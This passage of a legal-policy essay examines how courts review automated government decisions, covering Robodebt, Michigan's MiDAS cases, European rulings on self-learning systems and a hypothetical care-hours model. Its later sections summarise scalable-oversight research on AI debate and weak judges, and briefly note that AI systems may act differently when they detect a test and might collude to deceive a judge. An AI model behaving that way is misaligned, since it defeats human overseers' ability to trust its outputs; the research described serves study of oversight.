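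A court may not fix an unlawful system by ordering the agency to add a human to the process. Investigators handled the cases in the second row, and the agency still reversed nearly half of the findings. The two groups of cases may have differed in difficulty, so the table doesn't show how many errors the investigators prevented.

### Cahoo and official immunity

American states are generally immune from claims for damages in federal court, so Patti Cahoo and others sued agency officials and contractors, including SAS, the company that had scored Houston's teachers. Qualified immunity protects officials from such claims unless earlier cases had clearly established that what they did was unlawful.

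In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the federal appeals court for Michigan and neighbouring states refused to dismiss the claimants' due process claim. The judges reasoned that, if the allegations were true, any reasonable official would have known that the agency could not stop people's benefits and take their money without notice or a hearing. But a trial judge later refused to let the case proceed as a class action, which left only a few individual claims.

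In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit then gave immunity to the last two officials. The evidence showed that the four remaining claimants had stopped receiving benefits before MiDAS flagged them, and that the agency had sent notices, allowed 30 days to object, and taken money or refused new benefits only months or years later. No earlier case had clearly established that such notices were inadequate. The majority agreed that MiDAS was "difficult to defend as a matter of policy", and that it made no sense to let a program make findings about someone's intent.

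Judge Batchelder dissented because she thought a jury should decide whether the notices were adequate and whether the two officials were responsible. She pointed out that many people had learned of the accusation only when the agency seized their tax refunds or wages.

The majority said it would have ruled the same way if staff had done everything by hand. That may be true, but the immunity test still favours agencies that adopt new methods, because claimants are less likely to find an earlier case with similar facts. The court did not decide whether the notices were constitutional, so the next official may be able to use the same defence.

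### Bauserman and the time limit

Bauserman sued the agency itself in the state courts, where the first major dispute was whether he had met the six-month deadline for suing. The Michigan Court of Appeals held in 2017 that he and two other claimants were too late, but the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the six months ran from when the agency first took a person's property, not from when it issued the finding. Bauserman had sued nine months after the finding but less than three months after losing his refund, so his claim could proceed. Another claimant, Karl Williams, was too late even under this rule.

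Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency argued that the state constitution gave Bauserman no right to damages. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected this by four votes to three in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). Justice Cavanagh reasoned that a right without a remedy is not really a right. People can therefore claim damages from the state for breaches of its constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. The ordinary benefits appeal was not adequate, because the claimants were challenging how the agency had taken their money, not asking for another ruling on their benefits.

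Justice Viviano argued in dissent that only the legislature can create a right to sue for damages. He accepted that judges can order officials to stop violating the constitution, but thought that making taxpayers pay for past violations required a different kind of power. His argument has some force, since the majority gave little guidance on when another remedy is adequate. But an order to stop would not have helped Bauserman, because the agency had already stopped and refunded him. Only damages could compensate him for the months without his money.

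The two sides announced a $20 million settlement that October. The Court of Claims gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023) explains that the settlement covered only people from whom the agency had first collected money, such as a tax refund, on or after 9 March 2015, six months before Bauserman sued.

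That cutoff shows why Sales wants English judges to be more willing to extend their even shorter limit. Governments reply that they need to know when a decision is final to plan their budgets. This argument is weaker when one fault affected everyone, because the agency's records can still prove the fault years later and the agency must investigate it anyway. A court could extend the time for correcting decisions while limiting how far back compensation goes.

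### How long it took

| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| First wrongful decisions | About July 2015 | About October 2013 |
| Government stopped the practice | November 2019, after 4 years and 4 months | August 2015, after 1 year and 10 months |
| First court order that helped the victims as a group | June 2021, after 5 years and 11 months | January 2024, after 10 years and 3 months |

Amato's own order came after about four years and four months, but it applied only to her debt. In Michigan, no court ordered the agency to stop making automated fraud findings. The 2017 agreement came sooner than the *Bauserman* settlement, but it mostly confirmed what the agency was already doing.

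### Why so few people sue

Michigan's review covered 62,784 findings against people who had not appealed. Only 4,955 other cases from the same period, about 7% of the total, had gone through appeals, and suing is much harder than appealing.

The sums each person could recover are often too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Under Robodebt, the Australian government claimed an average of about A$4,100 from each person and recovered about A$2,000 from those who paid. The reasonable legal costs of the first class action equalled the amount taken from some 4,300 people. The Federal Court of Australia thought the case would probably never have started without the law firm's agreement to charge nothing unless it won and to cover any government costs the claimants had to pay. An outside funder supported the second round and took its share from the compensation. Its contract was for 20%, and the claimants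 asked the court to approve A$71.25 million, but Justice Beach allowed A$35 million.

People also need to know that they have something to challenge. A letter about a debt looks the same whether an official or a program calculated the debt, and someone who assumes an official checked the figures may simply pay. Even a person who suspects a software fault cannot tell that thousands of others received the same letter.

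People who sue may never get a judgment. Agencies have good reason to settle with a claimant who has a strong case, as Houston's school district did, and the claimant has good reason to accept. An agency can also correct one person's decision and argue that the case is moot, meaning that there is nothing left for the court to decide. Yorston lost this way in New Zealand. In Australia, Madeleine Masterton challenged Robodebt before Amato did, but the government cancelled her debt and her case never produced a ruling on the scheme. Claims for damages are harder to end this way, because a refund doesn't compensate for all the harm that came before it.

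Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of lawsuits over automated government decisions. The Nuffield Foundation's *Public law litigation in the automated state* describes a British project that will map the judicial review cases, but the project has no results yet. The Public Law Project, the charity running it, had recorded 55 algorithmic tools in its register by 2025. Alshehri (2025), in *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice*, examined documents from British courts, tribunals and ombudsmen and grouped the obstacles to review into lack of transparency, gaps in regulation and lack of expertise. The study does not measure how many claims each obstacle prevents. Without a count, a low number of judgments could mean that most systems are lawful or that most victims never reach a court.

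### Whether the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Some lawyers think courts influence agencies far more than the number of judgments suggests, because a department that expects to lose may change its system before a court rules. One example is the tool Sales mentions, which the British Home Office used to grade visa applications by risk. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, challenged it in court, partly because it used nationality as a factor. In 2020, before any judge had ruled, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool.

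Robodebt provides stronger evidence. The government kept the scheme going for almost three years after heavy public criticism began at the end of 2016. It gave way only when it was being sued in the Federal Court and its senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, had told it that the scheme was unlawful. By the time of the 2021 settlement, the government had refunded A$707.9 million, about 94% of what it had taken, without a trial judgment ordering it to.

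The threat of losing did not deter the government in the tribunal cases. It had lost repeatedly, but the rulings were private and did not bind it in other people's cases, so losing had little effect on it. A department has much more reason to fear a public ruling that applies to everyone affected.

The effect of the lawsuits in Michigan is hard to separate from that of auditors, journalists and members of Congress. The agency withdrew its findings against Bauserman three weeks after he sued, but it had already stopped using the computer to decide fraud cases.

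A policy change made under threat also sets no precedent for other agencies. The visa case ended early, so it produced no judgment on whether other departments may use nationality in a similar score. Claimants can partly avoid this problem by making a public declaration of illegality a condition of settling, as the *Prygodicz* claimants did in 2021.

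## Reviewing reasoning that judges cannot follow

Most of the systems that courts have rejected were simple, like Robodebt, or secret, like Houston's teacher scores. A learned model would be harder to review if the agency disclosed everything and the model did better than officials in a fair test, but no one could follow its reasoning. No court appears to have decided such a case yet.

Suppose a council uses a model like this to set the weekly hours of home care that disabled people receive. The model reads each person's assessment, medical records and carers' notes. Before adopting it, the council ran a year-long trial with 4,000 people. It randomly assigned half to the model and half to experienced officials, with the same total budget for each group. Avoidable hospital stays occurred among 240 (12%) of the 2,000 people whose hours the officials set and 160 (8%) of the 2,000 whose hours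 the model set. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large.

Daniel has muscular dystrophy, and the model then cuts his care hours from 40 to 28. The law requires the council to consider his needs, his wishes and how much his family can help. The council gives his lawyers the model, its training data and its logs. The lawyers' expert and the council's engineers agree that they cannot say why he got 28 hours.

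### Danaher's argument

Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that it is not enough for an agency in the council's position to say that it has hidden nothing and that its decisions have improved. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part. He is concerned with opacity, mainly the intrinsic kind, whereas many critics of such systems worry about the covert collection of personal data.

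He adapts an argument that the philosopher David Estlund made about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. It begins with the assumption that we should judge public decisions at least partly by their outcomes. Some people are better than others at telling which outcomes are good, so decisions would seem more legitimate if those people had most of the power. Estlund resists this conclusion because a legitimate procedure must be justifiable to the people it governs, in terms they can understand. Danaher replaces the experts with software and argues as follows:

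1. A legitimate decision-making procedure must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. That reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse, where software assigns each item to whichever shelf has room. The workers know the purpose is to save space, but they cannot find anything without the software's directions. He fears that government could gradually come to work the same way, because each new system would be faster or more accurate than what it replaced.

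The requirement of understanding is the most disputable part of this. People already accept decisions they could not explain, such as the approval of a new medicine. Danaher replies that this dependence on experts is a compromise and that we should reduce it if we can. He does not ask everyone to understand every detail, but he thinks knowing a system's general purpose is not enough, because treating people as moral equals means letting them examine the factors behind its results. Daniel's understanding would fall between these two levels. He can find out what information the model used, what its designers trained it to achieve, how it performed, and how his hours would change if a fact about him were different, but he can't learn why the facts about him together produced 28 hours.

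Danaher also holds that legitimacy depends on both procedures and results, since judging a procedure by its results alone could justify cruelty to witnesses if cruelty produced more accurate verdicts. But on this mixed view, a loss of understanding counts against a system without necessarily making it illegitimate. If the council's model keeps 80 people out of hospital, that must count in its favour, but Danaher's argument doesn't establish how much.

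The claim that algorithms reduce understanding is true only of some systems. A published points table may be easier to follow than the judgment of a nurse who gives no reasons. Danaher accepts that designers could in principle build systems people can understand, but identifies three obstacles. Trade secrets and government secrecy keep many systems from being disclosed, machine-learning models find their own patterns, and agencies add new programs to old ones until nobody can follow how they interact. A court can remove the first obstacle by ordering disclosure, but the other two remain in Daniel's case.

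People can also take part in a decision without understanding how it was made. The council could give Daniel a hearing before someone who can change his hours, even if that person cannot explain the model. Sales thinks such a hearing has value beyond the information it produces, because the person affected experiences being listened to by a fellow human being. He adds that models which predict the future from past behaviour can overlook people's ability to change.

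Danaher argues that opaque systems threaten legitimacy, though he doubts that governments should simply stop using them. His argument matters in court only where it coincides with a legal duty, such as giving reasons or hearing the person affected, because judges cannot set a decision aside on philosophical grounds alone.

### What a court can decide anyway

Much of judicial review doesn't require a judge to follow the model's reasoning.

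| Question | How the court could answer it for Daniel | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Did the council have the power? | Read the statute to see whether software may set his hours | Very little |
| Did he have fair notice? | Check whether the council told him of the cut and let him reply first | Whether the model made sensible use of his reply |
| Did the model use forbidden information? | Inspect the inputs, then rerun his file with that information changed | Other facts that stand in for it, such as a postcode that suggests ethnicity |
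| Did it treat like cases alike? | Compare him with people whose records closely match his | A difference that matters but is not in the records |

The court can test the last two more thoroughly than it could with officials. As Sales points out, a human who decides many cases cannot check each one against all the earlier ones for consistency. An expert with a copy of the model can run thousands of comparisons.

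The difficult question is whether the model gave each relevant matter proper weight. Suppose the expert changes one fact in Daniel's file, so that his mother can no longer lift him, and the model gives him 31 hours instead of 28. The test shows that his mother's help affects the result, so the council did not ignore it, but it doesn't show whether three hours is a sensible allowance for a 71-year-old woman lifting a grown man every day.

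English law narrows this gap. The House of Lords held in *Tesco Stores* (1995) that a planning authority must consider every relevant matter but may decide how much weight to give each, provided it acts rationally. A judge would therefore not ask whether three hours was the best figure. But if the hours had gone down when his mother became less able to help, the judge would have good evidence of irrationality without knowing how the model works. The law remains unresolved for cases where the figure is neither obviously absurd nor obviously right, and where an official could have defended it but nobody can explain why the model produced it.

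Sales mentions that courts could vary the intensity of review with the nature and extent of the opacity. A court could accept an explained figure if it was within the range of reasonable responses, but demand more supporting evidence for an unexplained one. The kind of evidence it should demand depends on how the law treats such systems.

### Forbidding systems that nobody can explain

French law comes close to a ban. In 2018 a group of senators challenged a bill that let public bodies make some individual decisions solely by algorithm. They argued that if an algorithm taught itself, officials could not know which rules they were applying. The Conseil constitutionnel, the court that reviews French statutes, upheld the provision in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018) but read strict conditions into it.

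A decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the public body must explain the algorithm's main features to anyone affected who asks. If the body cannot explain them without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. Anyone affected must be able to appeal within the administration, and whoever handles the appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone either. Fully automated decisions may not use sensitive data, including health data.

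The Conseil constitutionnel added that a public body must control its system well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled their case. It concluded that a decision may not be based solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules unless the public body controls and validates the changes.

The CJEU reached a similar result about air travel in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). An EU directive makes airlines hand booking data to national police units, which compare it with "pre-determined" criteria to look for possible terrorists and serious criminals. The judges held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. They also reasoned more generally that if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may lose the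 right to an effective remedy in court, particularly for discrimination.

Under the ruling, staff must check every match individually by non-automated means. A court reviewing a resulting decision must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them. The ruling interprets one security directive, so it does not directly govern care budgets. But Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023) treats the ruling as guidance on large-scale predictive policing and considers what it means for other EU schemes.

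The wording of both rulings addresses systems that change themselves. Daniel's council could freeze its model when it goes into use, and the model would then apply the same weights to everyone until the council replaced it. A frozen model can still be impossible to follow. It might fall outside the literal ban on self-revising algorithms, but it would be hard to reconcile with the French duty to explain and the CJEU's concern about remedies.

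A ban has the advantage of being easy for a judge to apply. It also protects the right to challenge a decision, which is of little use if nobody can tell Daniel what to challenge. And it would give vendors who want government contracts a strong reason to build systems that people can explain.

The main objection is that going back to officials would harm people who are not in court. If the trial results hold, it would lead to about 80 more avoidable hospital stays a year for every 2,000 people. Nobody knows in advance who those patients will be, so they cannot ask to be heard in Daniel's case.

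A ban on relying solely on the model is also easy to evade. In France, the council could not let this model decide alone because the model uses health data, so the council would have an official approve each allocation. The official would see the number 28 with no reasons, and could either accept it or guess. Danaher cites a discouraging example from chess. Teams of humans and computers once played better than either did alone, but highly ranked players could be a disadvantage in those teams because they second-guessed the computer too often.

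### Requiring models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to the assumption that a model has to be opaque to be accurate. In a widely cited 2019 paper, she argued that for high-stakes decisions agencies should use models that people can read instead of opaque ones with explanations added afterwards. If an explanation matched the opaque model perfectly, she reasoned, it could replace the model. An unfaithful explanation, one that matches the model imperfectly, will be wrong about some people's cases.

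Her best-known example used the Florida data from the dispute over COMPAS. A computer search produced a short list of rules that predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts that no one else will be arrested. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant could check it in a few seconds, and a judge could see at once that it uses sex, which might make it unlawful.

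Rudin's evidence is strongest for records that fit into a table, such as ages and numbers of convictions. It is weaker for photographs, recordings and free text, such as the carers' notes in Daniel's file. Danaher notes that making models interpretable seems to involve trade-offs. He adds that researchers often call a model interpretable when trained specialists can interpret it, which would not help most claimants.

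The council could measure the trade-off by building a readable model and testing it in the same trial. Suppose the model were a table of 20 factors, each worth a fixed number of hours, and 9% of people whose hours it set had an avoidable hospital stay. Out of 2,000 people, that would be 180 stays, 20 more than with the opaque model but 60 fewer than with officials. Many people would accept 20 extra stays so that everyone could see how the council had set their hours. If the rate were 11.5%, or 230 stays, giving up the opaque model would be much harder to justify.

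A flat rule that every model must be readable would treat these two results the same way. It seems better to require an agency to show that it seriously tried a readable model before choosing an opaque one. American courts already expect agencies to consider obvious alternatives, and the road safety agency lost *State Farm* partly because it had not. An agency could still build a poor readable model on purpose to justify the opaque one, so the court would need to know who built the readable model and how hard they tried.

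### Reviewing how the agency built and tested the system

A court could also examine the decisions of the people who designed the model instead of the model's reasoning. This was essentially Bazelon's approach to technical disputes, and it suits judges, who regularly assess whether officials asked sensible questions and kept proper records. Designers decide what the model should aim for, which information it receives and what counts as good enough, and they can explain those decisions in ordinary language.

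These papers might decide Daniel's case if they show that the designers trained the model to prevent hospital stays because hospital records were easy to count. The statute also requires the council to consider Daniel's wishes, and he used ten of his 40 hours to attend evening classes. A model trained only to prevent hospital stays is not designed to protect those hours. A judge could therefore find that the council had pursued too narrow a purpose, even if no one explained the figure of 28. This would also weaken the claim that the model is better than officials, because the trial measured only hospital stays.

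Sales proposes questions that fit this kind of review. Courts would ask whether the official considered if each input has an explainable and justifiable link to the decision's purpose, and how much importance the official gave to relevant factors outside the model. In an earlier lecture, he suggests that courts could experiment with directing the parties to agree a statement of how a system operates and what its tendencies are. This could save the court from hearing much of the expert evidence.

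The weakness of this approach is that careful people can still build a bad model. The designers may choose a sensible aim and document everything, and the model may still learn something absurd about people with muscular dystrophy. Tests before launch reduce that risk but don't remove it, and AI systems may behave differently when they detect a test. Agencies may also learn which documents satisfy judges and produce them regardless of the quality of the work.

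### Reviewing the record of results

Results are harder to fake than paperwork. If the council publishes what happened to everyone whose hours the model set, a court can see whether the model works outside the trial, for whom, and whether it is getting worse. A doctor may prescribe a drug without knowing exactly how it works, because trials have shown that patients who take it recover more often. A similar argument for using the model is strong, especially if the officials who would otherwise decide have a worse record.

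But Daniel is complaining about his own hours, and the trial shows only that the model did better on average across 2,000 people. It could have done so while getting worse results for a small group. If only 36 people in the trial had muscular dystrophy, their results would prove as little as those of the 20 disabled applicants in the earlier sample. The rarer a person's condition, the less evidence the record contains about people like them, and people with rare conditions are probably the most likely to need an exception.

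Care decisions also have no correct answer to compare the output with. An agency that predicts whether someone will be arrested can later check whether they were, but no later event shows how many hours of care Daniel should have had. The council can count hospital stays, complaints and falls, but someone still has to decide how much those matter compared with an evening class. Judges are reluctant to make that comparison, and in *R (A)* the UK Supreme Court warned against drawing courts into statistical exercises.

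A record of results seems much more useful for deciding whether the council may keep the system and what it must watch for than for deciding whether Daniel gets his 12 hours back.

### Asking experts or other AI systems to check

Judges who can't examine the model themselves could rely on someone who can. In a footnote to the 2025 lecture, Sales raises the idea of an algorithm commission to which courts could refer cases with possible systemic problems. It would have the technical expertise to examine code written for specific functions. A permanent commission could build knowledge from one case to the next, whereas the experts in a confidentiality ring usually cannot share what they learned. It could also test the council's model once on behalf of everyone the model affects.

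Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, has more confidence in the courts. In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she argues that judges should demand explanations of algorithms and decide case by case what counts as a good one. A defendant facing prison and an agency checking its own software may need different kinds of explanation. If judges keep asking, developers will have a reason to produce explanations, and public institutions will gain some influence over a field that private companies have largely shaped. But if nobody knows why Daniel got 28 hours, a court that insists on a reason may receive a plausible one that doesn't reflect how the decision was made.

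Danaher doubts that relying on experts solves the problem. A court reviewing automated decisions would depend on experts to explain the system, and would probably not feel confident enough to challenge the experts. Power would then move from the software to the experts, which is the epistocracy that Estlund warned about. Danaher also doubts that giving each citizen an AI assistant would help, because most people would have to rely on someone else to build it.

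Courts already rely on doctors and engineers without handing them the whole decision, so Danaher's worry may be somewhat overstated. Its strength depends on how well judges can tell good expert evidence from bad.

### What judges know about scientific evidence

American research on how well judges understand scientific evidence is fairly discouraging. After the Supreme Court told judges in *Daubert* (1993) to screen such evidence for reliability, Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges and published the results in 2001. Most of the judges supported this role, but only about one in twenty showed they clearly understood falsifiability, the principle that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. About as few clearly understood error rates. Many more understood peer review, perhaps because it means only that other scientists have checked the work.

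In 2000, Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff gave 144 Florida judges descriptions of a psychological study that one side wanted to use as evidence. Some versions had a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The judges were about as willing to admit the flawed study as the sound one.

Both studies are old, and neither involved software. Judges have had more training since then, and a judge with months to prepare and two opposing experts should do better than one answering a survey. Even so, Justice Abrahamson's admission about COMPAS in *Loomis* suggests the problem persisted. However complete the council's record of results is, a court must be able to interpret an error rate to use it.

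### Experiments with weaker judges

AI researchers study a version of the same problem, called scalable oversight. They look for ways that a person or a weaker AI system can check the work of a stronger one. In one proposal, called debate, two strong systems argue for opposite answers and the weaker party decides which is right.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological subjects that few of them would know, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, then chose again after seeing AI systems argue about them. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the subject.

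| What people saw or did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate between two AI systems | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI system arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, followed by a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly improved people's accuracy, while hearing a single advocate did not. This is relevant to English judicial review, where the judge may hear from no expert on the claimant's side. But even after a debate, people were wrong more than two times in five, and guessing would have made them wrong half the time. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only about 28% of judgments were made with that much confidence.

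Combining people's separate votes on the debate worked well, and letting them discuss it with each other had no measurable benefit. Judges on a panel might therefore benefit from each writing down a provisional view before they talk, although the participants were members of the public.

Carro and colleagues found no such reliable benefit when weaker AI systems did the judging. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A court that used a weaker AI system to check a stronger one could end up worse informed than before.

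In the experiments reported in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI system solved a programming or logic problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker system judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of the five combinations of models, where it raised a score that gives equal weight to the judge's success on correct and incorrect solutions by 7 to 16 percentage points. The judges improved mainly by accepting fewer incorrect solutions.

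The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two combinations where it made no difference, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism as if it were witness testimony. Most of the gain came from one independent critique, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. A single critique would also be much cheaper for a court than a long exchange of expert reports.

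In Daniel's case, a critic might say that the model relied on a two-year-old note saying he was "coping well", and that a newer note contradicts it. A judge can check this in the file. If the critic says instead that the model gives too little weight to tiredness from weak breathing muscles, the judge has nothing to check and can only decide whom to believe. Elasky and colleagues chose problems whose solutions a computer could mark as right or wrong, and don't claim their findings extend to questions without such answers.

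The size of the gap in ability between the checker and the system also matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures this gap with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in eleven. The researchers estimated how often trusted systems could successfully oversee a system 400 points stronger in general ability, using several stages of oversight where that helped. For debate, the estimate was 51.7%, and it fell as the systems became stronger. Greater general ability improved judges' performance in debate but helped debaters little, which is encouraging. However, the debaters in these experiments always opposed each other, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

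### Why mathematicians have a better checker

In mathematics, a weak checker can sometimes verify a much stronger solver's work with certainty. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some effort by hand, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 works. The check is equally reliable whether the answer came from an expert, a computer or a guess.

A much larger example came in November 2026, when the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open for many years. The theorem means that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot find the answer with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model,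 found the proof on the third day of a run.

Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has certified the proof. Someone writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and Lean rejects the proof unless each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. People can rely on the certificate without knowing how the AI system found the argument or trusting the company that ran it, but they still have to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture. The certificate does not depend on human experts understanding the proof, though they also worked through it and understood it, as Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026).

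Law has no equivalent of Lean for Daniel's question. Lawyers can't write "proper regard to his wishes" in a formal language until they settle what it means, which the two sides often dispute. A proof starts from axioms that everyone has accepted, but the facts in a legal case come from assessments and witnesses that may be wrong. Legal rules also have exceptions that nobody has listed in advance. Two competent judges can agree on all the facts and rules but disagree about whether a result is reasonable, without either having made a mistake that a program could find.

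Some legal requirements are precise enough to check by mathematical proof. A council could promise that nobody who needs a ventilator at night will get fewer than 20 hours of care, and that a more serious need will never reduce anyone's hours. Engineers can build some models so that rules like these always hold, or prove afterwards that they do, although proofs become harder as models grow. A judge could rely on a certificate that the rules hold, leaving fewer questions to decide.

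Daniel could learn from a certificate of this kind that the model never reduces anyone's hours because their mother has become weaker, but not whether three extra hours would be enough if his own mother became weaker. The council could have an official hear from Daniel and his mother, choose a number of hours and give a reason for it, and a court could review that reason as it would any other.
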